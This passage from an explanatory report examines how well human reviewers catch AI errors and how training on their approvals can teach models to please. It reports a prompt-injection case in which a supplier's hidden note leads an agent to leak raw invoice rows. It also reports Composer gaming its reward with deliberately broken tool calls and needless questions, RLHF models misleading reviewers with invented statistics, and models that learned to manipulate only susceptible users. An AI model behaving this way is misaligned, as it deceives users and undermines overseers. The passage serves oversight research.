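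*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information improves approvals. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

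Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs. The sessions took about 20 minutes.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
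| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last design, the reviewer sees a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. To see that this breaks the rule, she has to compare the statement with her original instructions, which appear on the same screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the final design, which organised the facts, reduced false approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the final design.

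Better information also made people reject more safe requests. Suppose the rates in the table applied to 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. Moving from the barest design to the fullest would cut false approvals from about 28 to 12, but it would raise the number of wrongly rejected drafts from about 79 to 135. At the median review times, the work would take about nine hours instead of four and a half. A hospital might accept the extra time and wrong rejections for letters about blood thinners but not for appointment reminders.

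Even with the most basic design, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed and the volunteers had several advantages. Reviewing was their only job, they had just 12 decisions to make, and on average half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of other work and met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Finding problems often gives reviewers a reason to keep looking, so the 75.8% figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare.

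The volunteers also saw only accurate statements. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce those statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The reviewer would get no warning about the rest, and a reassuring screen might make her less suspicious than a bare command would. Even with accurate statements, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the same number as with the plain log.

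### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closest to the hospital doctor who checks drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

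On average, the doctors caught about 33% of the errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. By subtraction, at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edited letter is therefore poor evidence that someone checked its content, which matters to anyone planning to train a model on such edits.

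Automation bias and anchoring could explain these misses. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, which fits automation bias. Anchoring happens when the first answer people see pulls their own conclusion towards it, whoever supplied it. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply about the child. The draft had suggested a stomach virus before they had settled on a diagnosis, and the two illnesses share symptoms such as vomiting.

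Automation bias and anchoring have different remedies, so it would help to know which caused more of the missed errors. The simulation did not test two predictions that could help tell them apart. If automation bias was the main cause, doctors should catch more errors when they believe that a junior colleague wrote the draft. If anchoring was, they should catch more when they write down a diagnosis before seeing the draft.

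Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have contributed to the problem, because reviewers grow more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. A better model could therefore lower the catch rate and still leave patients safer. If errors fell from 50 to 10 in every 1,000 drafts while the catch rate dropped from 60% to 13.6%, false approvals would fall from 20 to about 9. However, the remaining errors would be harder to find, and doctors would be less ready for them.

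The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. A doctor who has just seen a patient knows things that these doctors couldn't. The doctors in the study also had to deal with every draft, whereas people at work can ignore drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Ignoring a draft avoids its errors, unless the professional has already read and accepted a mistaken diagnosis in it.

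Review by clinicians can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because the clinician dictated the note herself and knows what it should contain, and because a misheard word often looks absurd. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The hospital's worst letters omitted dose changes.

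### Developers and AI-written code

There is little direct evidence on how often developers catch errors in AI-written code, though software should suit human review because a developer can run the code as well as read it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes formal research on developers' oversight practices as lacking. The studies below measure habits and after-effects, not the share of planted errors that professional developers catch.

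About half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who review the finished code carefully are evidently not much more careful about approving the steps that produce it. Reviewing the code may not reveal that an agent read a password file or deleted a backup while writing it.

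The survey found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of changed lines, were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This may only mean that some developers are more careful in general, but it also fits the idea that reviewers do better when they have something concrete to check.

Code review may be holding up better than action approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined data from a company that had told its engineers to double their output. If reviewers had become lax about AI-written code, the engineers who submitted it should have had to fix more of it afterwards. Engineers submitted a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, which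 faulty code shouldn't cause. After adjusting for this higher overall activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. The data didn't link fixes to particular files, so the analysis could have missed a modest rise in defects.

Reviewers don't seem to rush AI-written changes through. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may be scrutinizing the AI-generated code more closely, or the code may be worse.

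Students can often get past bugs in AI-written code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) recorded 2,636 sessions in which 917 students worked with code from an AI, some of it containing small faults that the researchers had inserted. The students succeeded in 89.57% of the sessions, but a student can succeed by asking for new code without finding the fault, so this isn't a catch rate. A program that gives the wrong answer also alerts its user to a problem, a signal that the doctor with a fluent letter doesn't get. In the survey, 51% of developers said they found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

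### Biased recommendations

A reviewer can handle each case as expected and still pass on a bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

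In a study described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or its recommendations were balanced. When the simulated AI favoured either group, people favoured that group too. When the bias was most severe, their choices followed the AI's about 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

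This result partly reflects automation bias, but the study's design also left participants little to catch. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, accepting the AI's choice never meant interviewing a worse one. The harm was in the pattern across recommendations, and each participant saw only one severely biased set. A recruiter who reviews hundreds of sets could notice the pattern, but only if someone tallies the results.

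The EU's Joint Research Centre found much less deference in its experiment with hiring and lending professionals, but the outcomes were still biased. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed each participant 12 pairs of applicants. Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from either a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" one that didn't, and the researchers told them which.

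Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. The advice still changed the results. Participants who worked alone somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against them. Participants often overrode the AI, but they followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so they were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice.

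The two experiments probably differ because Gaudeul and colleagues' participants had their own views about which applicants were better, and their earnings depended on the choice. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so the person and the AI together were worse at picking strong performers than the AI alone. This can easily happen when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and the reviewer can't tell which of its answers are wrong, because each override is then more likely to spoil a good answer than to correct a bad one.

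Combining a person with an AI can help when the person has another way to find good answers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who received AI recommendations and could also search for candidates themselves. On a gender fairness scale where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the recruiters' choices among them scored 0.791. The fairest results seem to have come from recruiters' manual searches after they had seen the recommendations. These searches were fairer than those done without any AI. The recruiters could go beyond the AI's list, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues' participants could only pick one of two applicants.

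### Skills that fade

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on skills that she may stop practising once the AI does the work. Bainbridge's irony of automation includes both this loss of practice and the operator's loss of awareness of what the system is doing. The loss of practice builds up over months, but an operator can lose awareness within an hour, as when a programmer returns to a session in which her agent has changed thirty files.

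The best-known recent evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with the roughly 184 they would have found at the earlier rate.

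That is a worrying drop among experienced people, but the study wasn't randomised, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have affected the result. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, also describes the evidence on skill loss as scarce.

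The Polish result also supports only half of Bainbridge's argument. It suggests that people get worse at doing the task alone, but the study didn't measure whether they get worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The first decline would probably lead to the second, since a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to notice one that the software missed.

### Which conditions raise the catch rate

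Showing reviewers what an action would do has the best experimental support. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the exact details, the original instructions and the history of the work caught about 50% more unsafe requests than people who saw a short description. Giving reviewers fewer requests should also help, though perhaps less than discussions of fatigue suggest. If people catch only 17% of clearly dangerous commands when they are fresh, an organisation that cuts requests by 90% but still shows the rest as bare lines of code may gain very little.

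Being able to work out the right answer without the AI also seems to help reviewers. Clinicians who check notes of their own words can do this, as can recruiters who run their own searches. This explanation fits most of the results, but the evidence for it is indirect because no experiment described here varied only what reviewers knew.

Reviewers who know about the risks are not necessarily more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The link between awareness and less careful review is probably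 because the people who rely on agents most also hear the most about their failures, not because awareness makes people careless. Either way, a training course that only warns staff about mistakes probably won't help them catch more.

Experience doesn't reliably help either. In the hiring experiment, people who had worked in hiring or used AI before were as easily swayed as everyone else. But participants who took a brief test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening candidates were 13% more likely to choose people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The test directed their attention to a particular error just before they could make it. A hospital could try something similar by asking doctors, before they open a draft, whether they changed any medicines during the visit.

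A moderate improvement in the drafts may prevent about as many false approvals as a large improvement in review. In the example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors and a 13.6% catch rate, raising the catch rate to 60% would reduce false approvals from 43 to 20. Halving the number of bad drafts would reduce false approvals to about 22, with no extra work for the doctors.

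## Does training on approval improve the work or teach models to please?

Training on reviewers' verdicts makes a model produce more of what reviewers approve. This improves the work only as far as reviewers can tell good work from bad, and the evidence on catch rates suggests that they often can't.

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and fails 40 times. Reviewers approve all 60 successes but also mistakenly approve 20 of the failures. If the developer then trains the model on the 80 approved attempts, a quarter of the training examples teach it to repeat a failure.

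The same calculation works for other figures. Let p be the share of attempts that are good, T the share of good attempts that reviewers approve, and F the share of bad attempts that they approve. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the share of approved work that is good is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

which in the example is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. If 80 of the 100 attempts had failed, the same reviewers would have approved 20 good ones and 40 failures, so two-thirds of the lessons would be wrong. Approvals are therefore least reliable on the tasks that the model does badly, which are the ones where it most needs training. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI systems that search for new knowledge, identifies a similar trap: as valid new results become rarer, even a low rate of false approvals can fill the collection with invalid ones.

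Training on wrongly approved answers makes a model perform worse. In *ContextRL* (2026), researchers trained a model for images and text on sets of 50,000 answers. Up to 30% of the answers in a set were wrong but had passed as correct. The more of these wrong answers a set contained, the worse the model did on most tests, especially in mathematics.

### Random misses and blind spots

Even so, a model can improve when a quarter of the approved outputs it trains on are failures, as long as reviewers miss failures at random. The model in the example failed 40% of the time before training. If it learns to copy the approved mix, it will fail 25% of the time. If reviewers again miss half of the failures in a second round, the failure rate will drop to about 14%.

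But reviewers tend to miss particular kinds of failure. Suppose the attempts are letters to patients, and the 40 bad ones include 20 that name the wrong drug, which doctors always notice, and 20 that omit a dose change, which they never notice. The model again learns to copy the approved mix:

| | Good letters | Wrong drug | Missing dose change | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
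| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| After one round | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| After two rounds | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100% | 0% |

The letters are better overall, but more of them omit a dose change than before. Further training on approvals changes nothing, because doctors now approve every letter.

Reinforcement learning could make this worse. If a letter that omits the dose change earns the same approval as a complete one and is easier to write, training may favour it. This would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the work the reward was meant to measure.

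Adding reviewers doesn't correct errors that they all tend to miss. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of a model's answers are right, as are 56% of the answers that pass a single check. However, most of the wrong answers are of a kind that passes the check three times out of four. If answers are instead accepted by a majority of many such checks, nearly all the wrong answers of that kind get through, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 50%.

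### Small models that retrained every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest test of learning from approval, in which small language models retrained every night on the day's approved attempts. The study includes 127 simulated runs. Most lasted 14 to 60 days, and six lasted a year.

In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights shopped for simulated users in WebShop, an imitation online store. It received 30 requests a day, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The user reacted to each attempt in words, and a judge decided which attempts to use in that night's training. The model then took a test of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests. Its score started at about 13.

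Kongsilp compared several judges over 14 days, with five runs for each (one of the self-judging runs crashed):

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The store's own score, which gives the true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after it had heard the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

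The two kinds of self-judging model had averaged 55 and 45 on day 7, but they later lost most of what they had learned. Stopping the experiment after a week would have made self-judging look effective. Five models that could see the user's reaction when judging themselves ran for a year and still ended at an average of 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

Training on true outcomes mostly taught the model to press the "buy" button. Before training, it completed a purchase in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the others. After 14 days of training, it completed a purchase in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The runs that collapsed were those in which the model stopped buying.

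Kongsilp next tried a separate judge, a second small model that saw the user's reaction but not the purchase. It stayed fixed throughout a run, so the shopping model couldn't change how it was judged. This worked fairly well with users who reacted bluntly. When users were sometimes polite about failure, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained on one to three polite farewells that the judge had wrongly scored as successes. In one of these runs, the model bought nothing, and the judge gave its top score to the user's reply, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

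An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite farewells and complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of the five runs with this judge were at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single farewell on the first night.

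### Customers who thanked the agent for failing

Even a judge that reads people perfectly can't learn from them what they don't know. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the models worked as customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another language model played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to make the changes. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't do it, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

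The judge correctly recognised such thanks as sincere, so 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model (1.7 billion weights) went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%. The smaller model fell less, from 21% to 15%, probably because it was trained on only about two conversations a day.

Training the larger model only on true successes also lowered its overall result, from 23% to 13%. Nearly three-quarters of the training examples came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. It improved on those tasks but got much worse at phone problems, which were missing from the examples. A hospital could have the same problem if most of the letters its doctors approved came from short, simple visits.

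Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among the model's lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Kongsilp warns that the figure is partly circular, because a model that has already stopped buying can supply only failures as lessons. Without the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

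The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all the models started at about the same level. In seven of 20 shopping runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned anything.

These numbers can't be assumed to hold for commercial systems. The models were tiny, every user was simulated, and on the first night a single bad lesson could make up most of the training. A large model that learns from thousands of approvals wouldn't collapse because of one bad lesson. Unlike the others, the models that learned from true outcomes got no second attempts at failed tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But the problem with the customers doesn't depend on the size of the model. If a hospital asked patients to rate their letters, most couldn't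 tell that a dose change was missing either.

### Two tricks that Cursor's agent learned

Cursor has caught Composer, the coding agent it trains on users' responses, exploiting its reward in two ways.

The first involved broken tool calls. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to send a correctly formed request to the software. The company originally left examples with invalid requests out of training, so a broken request could never receive a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to send broken requests deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company now counts these requests as failures.

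Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, which made this harder to recognise than a broken request. The reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

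In both cases the model avoided bad verdicts rather than earning good ones. Cursor's Tab model can also get a reward of zero by suggesting nothing, but the company often wants it to make no suggestion. When someone has asked an agent to do a job, a reward that lets it avoid the job without penalty is flawed.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting the data to calculating the reward can have a gap. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and object when it isn't, whereas a model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted cheat therefore helps expose a flaw in the training system.

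This is a good reply for tricks that users can see. A programmer soon notices an agent that asks questions all day and edits nothing. It is much weaker for code that works today and fails in three months, because nobody objects until long after training has rewarded the model for it. Jackson and colleagues also make their reply conditional on the reward capturing what users really want, which is the point in dispute. In the one case where they say how they found the trick, they found it through their own monitoring, not user complaints.

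### Models that learned to convince

Cursor's tricks made the agent visibly less useful. Training could also make bad work harder to recognise, which would be more worrying. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this, which tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Forty-five people then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

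| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, people's general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. After training, the first model backed wrong answers with invented statistics or cherry-picked quotations. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. Reviewers spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier.

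*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts doubt on what had looked like proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories used in training so short that the remaining text was enough to answer only about one question in eight. The model that supplied the rewards never saw the stories at all. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

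Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers or retrain the programming model, although about 30% of its problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing text was deliberate, because real reviewers often can't read a whole source either. They have a point, since a police supervisor who approves a summary without opening the 300-page file is in much the same position. But when Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking didn't come back. So the 2024 experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, and perhaps not very strong evidence about poorly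 informed reviewers.

Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They distinguish between paid raters and users, and consider the case against training on users' reactions better established. An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), describes training models on the reactions of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

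Later work found milder versions of the same problem. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a test about shopping, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric and true statements chosen to give a false impression. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that invented references fit this pattern well because raters can detect them only by looking them up, a laborious step that they usually skip.

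### Whether weak review and training make each other worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these effects could reinforce each other. A tired reviewer approves a fluent plan she has barely read. The developer counts her approval as a success and trains on it. The next version writes more confident summaries that are easier to skim. These make careful review harder, so her next approvals are even less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company measures approval but wants correct work that someone has properly examined.

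They call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Fatigue probably weakens review, but this is not fully proven, because the fall in the catch rate among Claude Code's testers came from comparing different groups of people.

When fatigue weakens review, the training data necessarily gets worse, and the damage is greatest where review used to work well. In the example of 100 attempts with 40 failures, a drop in the catch rate from 50% to 5% raises the share of failures among approved attempts from 25% to 39%. A drop from 17% to 5%, as among those testers, raises it only from 36% to 39%.

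Researchers have also shown, mostly in simulations, that training on bad approvals makes models worse or more misleading. At least one case comes from a major product. OpenAI reported in 2025 that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make a GPT-4o update too flattering.

The full loop is still a conjecture. Its least supported step is the last one, that models trained this way produce work that real people find harder to review. Wen and colleagues measured this directly, but their result is now in doubt. No study described here has followed the same reviewers through several versions of a model to see whether the quality of review and the quality of the work decline together.

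Kongsilp's runs suggest that a model can keep getting worse even when a separate judge never tires or changes. Models that took in a few bad lessons produced more failures and went on learning from them. But training on users' responses has also improved real products. After Cursor trained Composer 1.5 on such responses, slightly more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to please.

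A sensible and inexpensive first step for developers is to check whether reviewers agree with one another. If two reviewers often give opposite verdicts on the same output, at least one of them is giving verdicts that are poor training data. Yet most major papers on RLHF don't report how often reviewers agree, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues would go further and accept training on approvals only if the developer audits the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. The planted errors they recommend for tired reviewers could serve as one such measure.

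### Leaving out unclear verdicts

The simplest protection is to train only on clear verdicts. Kongsilp's improved judge did this, and it prevented most of the early collapses. But the judge accepted only 10% to 13% of the model's good attempts, which left about two lessons a day, while the models that learned from true outcomes got 20 or more. By day 60 the four surviving runs had fallen to scores between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and proposes a run with true outcomes but only two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons is the cause.

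A more accurate model for judging reactions would help only to a limited extent. Kongsilp used a much larger model to label examples for the judge, and the larger model labeled half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones as approval.

Getting clearer verdicts in the first place may be more productive. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined how 32 AI products and features collect feedback and found that the forms were often hard to locate and used unclear terms. A thumbs-up could mean that the answer was correct, it was pleasant to read or the user was grateful for the effort. A hospital could instead ask the doctor whether the list of medicines is right, and leave the letter out of training if she doesn't answer.

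None of this helps when a reviewer is clear, sincere and wrong, as the airline's customers were.

### Checking approvals against outcomes

Solving that problem requires finding out what happened after the approval. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a shopping assistant. A language model played the customer, who described what they wanted, received a product recommendation and gave a rating. The researchers also calculated how much the customer actually benefited, scoring no purchase as 0 and an unsuitable product as −1. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

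Training an assistant on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation raised their satisfaction, but the real benefit to them fell below zero. In one case, the assistant told a customer who wanted a very high-resolution television that two sets had that resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then let the customers see what they had bought before they gave a rating. Satisfaction and real benefit now rose together, and the assistant admitted that no television on offer had the feature. The assistant trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so the researchers simulated the outcomes with a language model that didn't take the assistant's sales talk into account. The simulation could be wrong, but the assistant couldn't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

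A simulation can supply such an outcome only if it has the relevant facts, and here it had a complete table of product features. The hospital has no such table, but a pharmacist could compare a random sample of approved letters with the visit notes and prescriptions. If 8 of 200 approved letters left out a dose change, the team could estimate that about 4% of its training examples would teach the model to do the same, and roughly how many letters to correct before training. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. People don't do these things to be polite, but the actions come late and many failures never lead to one.

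Software can sometimes test the outcome immediately. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that repeatedly rewrite the instructions for an AI agent, mostly for reviewing contracts. A language model approves or rejects each rewrite, and the software then reruns the agent on a set of test cases. Six approved rewrites made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the software reversed them. The reviewer was a model, but a person can't tell from reading instructions how an agent will behave either.

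Checking outcomes is the most valuable of the three remedies because only it can reveal failures that reviewers missed.

### Limiting retries

Many systems let a model retry after each rejection until a reviewer approves. If the task is beyond the model, every retry gives the reviewer another chance to approve a wrong answer. A reviewer who catches 50% of wrong answers has a 50% chance of approving one on the first attempt and a 97% chance of doing so within five attempts. The more retries an approved output took, therefore, the more likely it is to be a wrong answer to a hard task.

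In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programs that models rewrote until they passed a set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed those tests but failed a more thorough set. When the researchers penalized each such program, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models and a large penalty, it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model.

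Retries can also spoil good work that a reviewer has wrongly rejected. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged 540 of a model's answers, 67 of which were correct. A second attempt fixed 58 wrong answers but made 50 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight correct answers.

A model given feedback may simply learn what that particular reviewer will accept. Wahi caps retries at three partly for this reason, since a proposal that succeeds on the third attempt "may simply be better targeted" at the judge. The cap limits the problem but doesn't remove its cause, so a team that wants to train on approvals can also record how many attempts each one took and have somebody check approvals from later attempts before training on them.

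## Who can reject a release, and whether the rejection holds

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's main model even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. Part of the problem was bad training data, because the company had trained that version partly on users' approvals. The other part was that a reviewer can judge a model correctly and still have no effect if the people who want to release it are free to ignore her.

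### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means pleasing users even when it does them no good. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

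OpenAI trains such updates with a reward that combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

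An invented example shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the extra signal from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If each signal makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, even though the main signal itself hasn't changed.

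Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results were generally good. Experienced staff also talked with the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process didn't test for it.

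Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to flatter would do better on such a test than one that hadn't. There was good reason to give the testers' impressions more weight, because they didn't depend on the ratings.

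The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty model for four or five days.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality would become reasons to block a release. Previously, its tests for hallucination and deception had served more to track progress than to stop a launch. The company also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. But it didn't say who would decide, or what would happen if that person and the product team disagreed.

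### A refusal to release in 2026

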